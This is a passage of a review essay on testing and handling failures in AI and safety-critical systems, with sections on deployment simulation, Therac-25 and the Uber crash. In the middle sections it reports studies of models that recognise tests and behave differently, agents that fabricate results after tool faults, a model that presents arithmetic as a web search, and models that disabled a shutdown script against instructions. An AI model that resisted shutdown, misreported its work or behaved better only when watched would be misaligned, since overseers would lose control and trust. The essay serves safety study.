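Developers can find some failures before release by testing whole runs. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer service agents on simulated customers before real customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations took under ten minutes, and the screen caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads tool calls. The agent chose which tools to call, but tools that could change an account returned invented responses. The simulation could therefore show that an agent requested the wrong payment, but not how the real payment system would handle the request. Nubank still evaluates changes on live customers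 before deciding whether to deploy them.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tests an unreleased model on real conversations instead of invented questions. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, deletes that model's answer, and has the new model write its own. Another model grades the new answers for unwanted behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. The share of bad answers forecasts the rate after release, and OpenAI can later check the forecast by grading real traffic in the same way.

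OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a trial on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The trial covered releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or about 7. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger.

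OpenAI finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes and made its other forecasts in retrospect. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), adds that even the GPT-5.4 forecasts used a change to the method that OpenAI made after the model's release.

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. The existing tests did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

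A much simpler method did better. It assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption on 11 of 20 behaviours but had no better score on average. It beat the assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially and on 3 of the 9 others. Developers most need warning of substantial changes, though nobody knows before release which behaviours will change.

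The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. According to Williams and colleagues, the method would have revealed this behaviour in GPT-5.1 before release. But for GPT-5.4, its forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live product. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

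Even a perfect copy of the live product would leave other gaps. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The main trial left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products built on the models, so it would not cover a medical assistant that used GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's programming interface. The simulation also covers only the next answer, so it cannot show how a bad answer changes the rest of a conversation. The same kind of grader judged the answers before and after release, so if it overlooks some form of deception both times, the forecast will still look accurate.

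OpenAI separately tried the method on 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, using another model to imitate the tools so that the agent could not damage live systems. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%. This result shows that the simulated sessions looked realistic to one judge, which is a lower standard than correctly predicting the harm an agent would do.

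### When a model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. Test results can be misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and almost all of the traditional tests as tests.

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises tests is to search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a test". However, a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two of Anthropic's models. When asked after a conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%.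 Unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who counted only those would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

Smaller models show a similar gap between their internal signals and their outputs. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal signals of six open models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of recognition. But some of the recognition suggested by the internal signals may be sensitivity to format, since a model can react to multiple-choice formatting without identifying the purpose of the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports an experiment that separated the format of a prompt from its context. The best open model scored only 0.622, and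 another fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing.

Experiments on behaviour give mixed results, which may partly depend on how a model interprets the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and false descriptions of the test's purpose moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

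*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports a related pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open model. The researchers chose 55 harmful requests that often led the model to mention a test and collected 500 answers to each.

| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No test | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 79.8% |

The table alone does not show that talk of safety tests causes refusals, because the most dangerous requests might produce more of both. The researchers therefore inserted sentences about one kind of test or the other into reasoning that had mentioned neither. Ten of the 11 sentences shifted the refusal rate in the predicted direction, though by widely varying amounts.

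A newer model may respond to a much subtler hint. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, and in some runs added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. If the 34% reflected real use, a developer who relied on the labelled test would underestimate the problem about fivefold. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the result tentative. The result also fits Hsu and Arnesen's findings better than it first appears, because the added line hints that the test is about conduct.

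Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, edited the parameters of three open models to strengthen or weaken the signals associated with recognizing a test. On realistic requests, weakening these signals doubled the number of harmful tasks that Qwen3 carried out, while strengthening them increased harmful compliance in some of the other models. Because the effect differs between models, a developer can't apply the same correction to every model's score.

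Such edits may affect more than a model's recognition of tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on neurons in the open model QwQ-32B whose activity differed when the model's reasoning mentioned a test. Holding these neurons' activity at its ordinary average almost eliminated mentions of tests and reduced refusals. Refusals also fell on questions where the model had never mentioned a test, from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding the same number of random neurons fixed reduced refusals on those questions only to 54.5%.

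Feng and colleagues estimate that the missing text explains 4–10% of the overall fall, and that the neurons' direct contribution to refusing explains about half. Unspoken recognition could account for up to 39–47%. A developer who suppresses these neurons to reveal a model's "real" behaviour may partly be switching off its refusals, and would then overestimate the danger. These estimates come from one model and may not hold for others.

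Researchers also do not yet have a reliable way to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a particular symbol in its answer when it treated a prompt as a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. The symbol showed which prompts the model had treated as tests, and none of the three families of internal detectors they tried could reliably identify those prompts. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write code in a different style during tests. After they removed every detected mention of a test from the reasoning, a difference in style of 7 percentage points remained in one model and 65 in another.

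Models' awareness of being tested already affects how far test results can be trusted. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs that recognising a test had affected a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of whether behaviour got better or worse, or by how much. Running the same tasks with and without cues that they are tests would help to answer that. Comparing test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, would also help.

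### Testers under time pressure

In all these methods, people must choose tests and interpret results, and a deadline may change how well they do it. Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues studied this in *Time Pressure* (2014), with 97 observations from 54 participants. The tasks were writing test cases and reviewing a requirements document, and the researchers varied which participants worked under time pressure on each.

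Participants under pressure got more done per unit of time. The gain was about 1.28 standard deviations for writing tests, which is large, and 0.65 for the review. The researchers found no statistically significant drop in the quality of the results or increase in frustration. They concluded that moderate pressure for limited periods can make well-structured tasks more efficient. An experiment of this size could have missed a drop in quality, but the result counts against the idea that any deadline ruins testing.

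Efficiency can also rise while more faults remain. Suppose a tester finds ten faults in four hours, or eight in two hours under pressure. The rate rises from 2.5 faults an hour to 4, but two more faults stay in the product. Whether the company benefits depends on how it uses the two hours saved.

In *More Testers* (2013), Mäntylä and Itkonen had 130 students test software, some in a fixed two-hour session and some with as much time as they wanted. Five people working two hours each found 71% more defects than one person working 9.9 hours. Different people notice different things, though they also file duplicate and mistaken reports that somebody has to sort out. The result supports dividing the work among more people, not shortening the schedule while keeping the same team.

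Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, may affect which tests people write. For the hospital alarm, a confirming test might enter a dangerously high heart rate and check for an alert, while a test that goes beyond the specification might enter a heart rate of zero to simulate a loose sensor. *A Controlled Experiment on Time Pressure and Confirmation Bias in Functional Software Testing* (Salman, Turhan and Vegas, 2019) found that 42 graduate students wrote significantly more confirming tests than tests of the second kind, and that time pressure did not significantly increase the imbalance. Giving such testers another week may therefore produce mostly more confirming tests, unless something also prompts them to look elsewhere, as CheckList's list of capabilities did.

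Students may be adequate substitutes for professionals in some experiments. Salman, Misirli and Juristo found in *Are Students Representatives of Professionals in Software Engineering Experiments?* (2015) that the two groups performed similarly when both were using a programming method for the first time. But a professional who has spent years on one braking system may know enough to spot a strange result that a student would accept.

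These experiments differ from testing at a company more in the situation than in the people. A student in a short session has a clear task and loses nothing by reporting a fault. A company tester nearing a launch may have worked long hours for months, may know that a serious finding will delay the release, and may have a manager who can overrule it. The experiments also cut the time allowed for a task that fits in one sitting, whereas a company might cancel the final weeks of a search for rare failures. The experiments are reasonable evidence about short, well-defined jobs such as writing tests from a specification. Researchers learn about the effects of fatigue, career worries and overruled findings mainly from testers' accounts and from investigations after something has gone wrong.

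## Experiments on detecting and handling errors in use

Researchers test error handling by giving a system unfamiliar data, breaking one of its components on purpose, or timing people as they take over from it. Error-handling mechanisms generally work much better on failures that produce an obvious signal, such as an error message, than on wrong values that look normal.

### Spotting unfamiliar data

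The simplest mechanism checks each input before the model uses it. The hospital alarm could reject a heart rate of zero, or a body temperature of 98 degrees, which suggests the thermometer is reporting Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Such rules take little effort to add, but they only catch values someone thought to forbid.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data, without a rule for each difference. A detector scores how familiar each input looks, often using the model's confidence or internal signals, and raises an alarm if the score is too low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses road signs to show where unfamiliar inputs come from. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the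 training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the data.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers do not, as when a car trained on daytime images drives at night. In a semantic shift, a kind of thing absent from the training data appears, such as a sofa. Researchers call unfamiliar inputs "near" if they closely resemble the training data and "far" if they don't. They usually expect near inputs to be harder to detect. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), a study of 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, found that detection also depends on which region of the image matters for the model's task.

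### Why good detection scores can mislead

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, here the chance that an unfamiliar input scores as stranger than a familiar one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) examined detectors for networks trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. AUROC was high for many kinds of unfamiliar image. But flipped or very slightly altered photographs scored close to normal ones, while butterflies and handwritten digits scored as much stranger. A threshold high enough to avoid constant false alarms would therefore miss more of the altered photographs than of the butterflies or digits. Rain smeared on a car's camera lens may be a similarly subtle change, but it could still make the network miss more obstacles.

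Results also transfer poorly between tasks. *TASTE* (2026) reports that performance varies substantially with the dataset and the type of corruption, and *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changes with the kind of images the model was built for. Related methods try to predict a model's accuracy on shifted, unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten of them on 29 datasets and found that they work for some shifts, such as artificial image corruption, but not for all complex real-world ones.

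Mistakes in a benchmark can distort the scores too. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326 for one detector, much worse than guessing. The test had labelled a class of documents as unfamiliar although the model had trained on it. When that class was left out of training, the score rose to 0.911. The paper then checked 24 standard pairs of datasets and found no sign that the usual way of building benchmarks causes this problem. However, *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* found an image in a supposedly unfamiliar test set that duplicated one in the familiar set.

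A detector that scores well can still raise many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it raises about 53 false alarms for every correct one. A car that braked at every alarm would be dangerous, so its developer would probably make the detector less sensitive, and it would then miss more unfamiliar scenes.

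*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Many detectors measure how unsure a model is about which known label to choose, which doesn't establish whether any of those labels fits the input. A network trained only to recognize cars, cyclists and pedestrians might label a sofa as a car with 98% confidence. I think this objection is right about detecting unfamiliar data, but a developer mainly needs to know when the output is likely to be wrong. If a model handles an unfamiliar input correctly, the developer doesn't need to reject it.

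### Referring doubtful cases to people

A model can abstain when its confidence is low and refer the case to a person. Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases that the model still answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. (Avižienis and colleagues use "coverage" for something else, the share of errors that a mechanism catches.)

Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. A detector refers 1,000 cases to people, and 300 of the errors are among them. The model answers the other 9,000 cases and gets 200 wrong:

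- coverage = 9,000/10,000 = 90%
- selective risk = 200/9,000 ≈ 2.2%, down from 5%
- share of errors caught = 300/500 = 60%

The detector is clearly useful, since referring 1,000 cases at random would catch only about 50 errors and leave the risk at 5%. But 700 of the referrals are needless, and they would take about 58 hours of clinicians' time if each took five minutes.

The benefit depends on how accurate the clinicians are. If they get 10% of the referred cases wrong, they add 100 errors to the model's 200, and the total falls from 500 to 300. If they get 30% wrong, the total stays at 500. Their error rate could be that high if the referred cases are hard for people too, or if clinicians see so many needless referrals that they stop looking carefully.

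Experiments show that abstention can work well when the data in use resemble the test data. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv set a confidence threshold for an image classifier that was allowed five guesses per picture. The threshold guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of at most 2% while the classifier answered almost 60% of cases. The guarantee does not hold if the data change. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that confidence scores became less reliable as images grew more distorted, even when the scores had matched accuracy well on ordinary images. Abstention may therefore fail when it is most needed, such as when a hospital starts admitting a different kind of patient.

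### A simple controller behind a complex one

A runtime monitor often cannot check whether an output is right, because nobody knows the right answer yet. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, describes the usual substitute, which is to watch for changes in the inputs or predictions. For example, the hospital might investigate if the alarm starts flagging 9% of patients instead of 4%. This can reveal a gradual problem that affects many patients, but not that the alarm missed one particular patient.

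For moving machines, engineers can pair the monitor with a backup controller that is simple enough to verify. Lui Sha described this design, known as Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The complex controller runs the machine until it nears a state from which the simple one could not bring it to safety. The monitor then switches to the simple controller. In Sha's laboratory, people could upload their own control software for balancing a pendulum, and the simple controller took over if the software was about to let the pendulum fall.

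In a car, the simple controller could just brake. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to start braking, and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 43 metres

to stop. If the monitor switches whenever an obstacle is within 43 metres plus a margin, the car always stops in time, however badly the main planner behaves.

This proof assumes that the monitor detects the obstacle and that the obstacle stays still. If the sofa gives a weak radar echo and the monitor detects it only at 30 metres, the car still hits it at about 13 metres per second. The design also needs a simple rule for detecting danger, as the boiler's shut-off device does, and no such rule exists for a chatbot's medical advice.

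### Backing up one program with another

When no simple backup is good enough, a developer can run several complex programs and compare their answers. If each of two programs fails on 0.5% of inputs, and the failures are independent, both fail on only 0.0025% of them.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for the same missile-defence problem, without working together. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program. Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.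 The test statistic they published implies that there would have been only about 126 cases of multiple failure if the programs had failed independently.

Programs written by people who never talk to each other can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose no program fails on 99% of inputs, and each program independently fails on half of the remaining 1%. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, and both fail on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%. This is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. The second program is still worth having, because it catches half of the first one's failures, but a developer who assumed independence across all inputs would have expected it to catch 99.5% of them.

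The same reasoning applies to backing up one AI model with another. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

A model that checks another's work can also reject good answers. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) first built a monitor in which a stronger model judged whether an agent had made up its answer. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. A backup check is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as a calculation instead of another model's judgment.

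### Handing control to a person

A car can also ask its driver to take over. Researchers study this in driving simulators, where the car drives itself until an alarm sounds. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, in which drivers needed around three seconds on average to take over. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

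The slowest drivers matter most for safety, but an average takeover time does not show how slow they are. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to resume control of an automated car at 70 miles an hour with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds when the driver had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At that speed a car covers about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26. Drivers would presumably respond faster in an emergency, but they would have only about 3.2 seconds before reaching an obstacle detected 100 metres ahead.

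Drivers can also hold the wheel without being in full control of the car. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds reacted sooner, but they braked more and checked their surroundings less. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

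Real drivers may do worse than these results suggest. People in a simulator know that something is likely to happen within the hour, while a car owner may go months without an alarm. The studies also assume that the car sounds an alarm, but if its network classifies a sofa as a shadow, the car has detected no problem that would trigger one. A handover therefore works best for problems that the car can detect in advance, such as the end of a mapped road, and the car still needs to be able to stop by itself if nobody responds.

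### AI agents with broken tools

AI agents' tools sometimes fail, and researchers test how agents cope by fault injection, an established engineering method of causing failures on purpose. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models multi-step tasks and caused one tool failure in each run. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error message, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked, so some of the apparent detections may have been luck.

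Agents also recover less often when a tool returns a wrong value than when it returns an error message. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even with a prompt that warned of tool failures, the models recovered from about 81% of temporary failures that came with an error message, but only 28% of those that came with a plausible wrong result.

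An agent that misses a failure may give a wrong answer with full confidence. Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents through 2,100 runs with a planned fault. In 17.3% of these runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. The rate was 38% when a tool returned only part of the data and 15% when it denied access. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales file, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When tools returned partial or corrupted data, agents rarely made the same call more than twice. Similarly, a hospital agent that received half of a patient's medication list could wrongly report that a new drug was safe.

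It is less clear whether more capable models handle faults better. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected faults in the same proportions as in public reports about tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Average scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its normal score than one with 20 billion, although the uncertainty was wide and both models came from the same family. Zhu and colleagues found that, among six open models, ordinary success rose by 18 percentage points with a tenfold increase in size, but recovery rose by only 5.

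Newer models do very well on simple faults. In one set of experiments in *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known result. But the prompt gave them the exact text to write, so the task was mostly to follow a procedure. On harder planning tasks in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Opus 5.5 finished 48 of the 105 runs in which it hit an execution error, such as faulty code. Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished 16 of its 28 such runs.

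These experiments do not show how often tool failures cause harm in practice. *Claw-Eval* (2026) attributes only 8.2% of agents' failures on general tasks to a tool error from which the agent never recovered, and 21.9% to acting without first gathering the available information. The outcome of a run can also be hard to interpret. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two agents can receive the same fault and give the same wrong answer, even though only one later saw data that contradicted it. That agent ignored evidence, while the other may have had no way to discover the mistake.

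### Better messages, advice and checks

Sometimes the easiest improvement is to the tool's error message. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested five OpenAI models on tasks where a login had expired. The agents had a login tool but could not run terminal commands.

| Error message | Tasks recovered, average of five models | Tasks recovered, GPT-6 Astra |
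|---|---|---|
| States the cause only | 82% | 75% |
| Adds a terminal command to run | 45% | 6% |
| Names the login tool instead | 84% | 75% |

GPT-6 Astra usually stopped when told to do something it could not do, even though it had a tool that would have solved the problem. For services that limit how often an agent can call them, replacing the message "Wait before retrying" with one that named the call to repeat raised recovery from 6% to 88%.

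Errors that occur naturally show a similar pattern. *LH-Bench* (2026) reports that coding agents recovered from more than 85% of errors with structured messages, such as those from a compiler, but only 17% of those with ambiguous configuration signals. The ambiguous errors may also have been harder to fix, so the messages may not explain the whole gap.

General advice is less dependable. Gupta compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder to take another turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success by 8.3 percentage points and had no clear effect on two other models. In all 20 cases where only the neutral reminder led to success, the advised agent stopped and reported that it could not finish. The advice included an instruction to report incomplete work if a step remained blocked. A later version that also identified the actions that had already gone through raised GPT-4o mini's success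 by about 10 points.

Advice also helps little with faults that an agent has not noticed. Kraishan found that asking agents to check every result did not improve detection. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent data, which reduced made-up answers overall but not when a tool returned partial data.

Checks outside the model can do more. Kaynar and colleagues rebuilt their monitor so that ordinary code compared the numbers in an answer with the tools' outputs and recalculated totals, while a model handled only the remaining questions. The monitor asked the agent to correct a suspect answer instead of blocking it. Made-up answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, however, made-up answers fell only from 38% to 32%, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. A better check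 would compare the number of rows received with an expected count from a separate source.

Retrying works for only some faults. In *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), automatic retries helped the weakest of five agents pass all its tests with timeouts, up from 3 in 10. On tests with outdated data, it still passed only 3 or 4 in 10 because retrying returned the same outdated figure.

### Undoing and stopping

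Retrying can do harm when the action has already happened. Suppose a hospital agent orders a dose, the pharmacy system accepts it, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the patient may get two doses. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure on business tasks. Agents that simply retried caused duplicate actions in 53% of runs with two small open models, and in 66% with Google's newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

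The right response to a failure depends on when it occurs. The table shows how often two commercial models recovered on four tasks, counting only runs where the model could do the task without a fault.

| Method | Failure before the action | Failure partway through | Action complete, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a unique key for each action | 77% | 0% | 46% |
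| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

A unique key lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it, but only if the service supports such keys. When Sah and colleagues added this support to every service in the 12 test tasks, the commercial models recovered in 97% of runs and caused no duplicates. A hospital buying an agent should therefore ask whether the pharmacy system supports these keys, as well as asking about the model.

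Rolling back to an earlier saved state works well for a database the developer controls, but Sah and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly because an agent cannot take a snapshot of someone else's payment or cloud service. Undoing a payment means sending the money back in a second payment, and some actions, such as giving a drug, cannot be undone. It is often safest to delay the irreversible step until the agent has finished its checks.

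Shutdown has a similar weakness, because it can leave a task half done. For example, an agent might be stopped after cancelling a patient's old prescription but before ordering the new one. A shutdown procedure therefore needs to finish or reverse the current step, or at least tell someone where it stopped. The next section describes some real accidents in which the fallback made things worse.

The agent must also be unable to interfere with the stop control. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed not to. The models could do this because the script was on a computer they controlled, so developers should put the stop control on a separate system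 that the agent has no permission to change.

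## Accident and incident investigations

Experiments usually test one mechanism at a time, but most accidents involve several failures, including some in the organisation that built the machine. Some of the best-documented cases involve a radiation machine, two self-driving cars, an airliner and a chatbot. In most of them, somebody had a warning before anyone was harmed. The evidence of commercial pressure is extensive for the airliner and mostly indirect for the others.

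### Software in place of interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used in electron treatment, because the equipment that shapes the X-rays absorbs most of the energy. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the beam is at X-ray strength while the turntable is in another position, the patient gets an enormous dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam in this situation. AECL left many of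 these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

On 21 March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, but a programming fault meant it checked for edits during only the first part of that time. She made the correction too quickly for the software to register it fully, so the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The patient should have received 180 rads of radiation. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. Three weeks later, she made the same correction while treating another man, and both patients died of their injuries.

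One person wrote the Therac-25's software over several years. AECL's quality assurance manager told hospitals that the company had tested it for 2,700 hours, but when questioned, explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if those hours were free of failures and typical of hospital work, the rule of three would support only a claim of less than one failure in 900 hours. They may not have been typical, because the fault appeared only when someone edited the treatment data quickly, as operators do after months of practice. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident, and its physicist had to practise typing before he could reproduce the fault.

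AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, partly on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It still gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the number.

The machine in Tyler detected a problem, stopped, and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. It showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 requested, because the overdose had overwhelmed the sensors. The software treated the problem as minor and only paused treatment, so the operator could resume by pressing a single key, and she did. The patient was getting up to look for help when the second dose hit him.

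Therac-25 operators had learned to carry on after error messages. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator's instructors had led her to believe that an overdose was virtually impossible. A clearer message might have prevented the second dose, but not the first. Leveson and Turner call the interface "a side issue" and put more weight on AECL's decision to make safety depend on software.

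Their strongest evidence comes from the older Therac-20, which had the same software fault. At the University of Chicago, new students edited the settings in unusual ways and blew the machine's fuses, sometimes three times a week. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt. This comparison is about as close to a controlled experiment as an accident investigation gets, because the Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared the fault but only the Therac-20 had an effective interlock.

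The interlocks also hid the fault, because users experienced it only as a nuisance. AECL reused older code in the Therac-25, but the code's good record was partly due to hardware that the new machine lacked. A developer who puts an existing AI model into a new product faces a similar problem if the model's safety record depends on checks in the old product.

AECL had several warnings before the Tyler deaths. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the problem. They suspected a faulty switch, changed the design, and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at a clinic in Yakima, Washington, later cited this claim to explain why they had not believed that one of their patients had received an overdose. In November 1985, Canadian regulators asked AECL to add an independent check on the turntable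 and to make the machine end treatment after a dose-rate malfunction. AECL did not add the check, and it only reduced the number of restarts allowed after a malfunction from five to three.

There is little evidence that commercial pressure caused any of this. AECL and its French partner cited competitive pressures when they ended their collaboration in 1981, and Leveson and Turner observe that more companies were deciding hardware interlocks were not worth the expense. But they also suggest that companies trusted software too much, which could equally explain AECL's choice. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about AECL's management and quality control is incomplete.

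### A pedestrian with a changing label

Investigators had much better records of the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The table condenses the log published in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents.

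| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
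| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane, so a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

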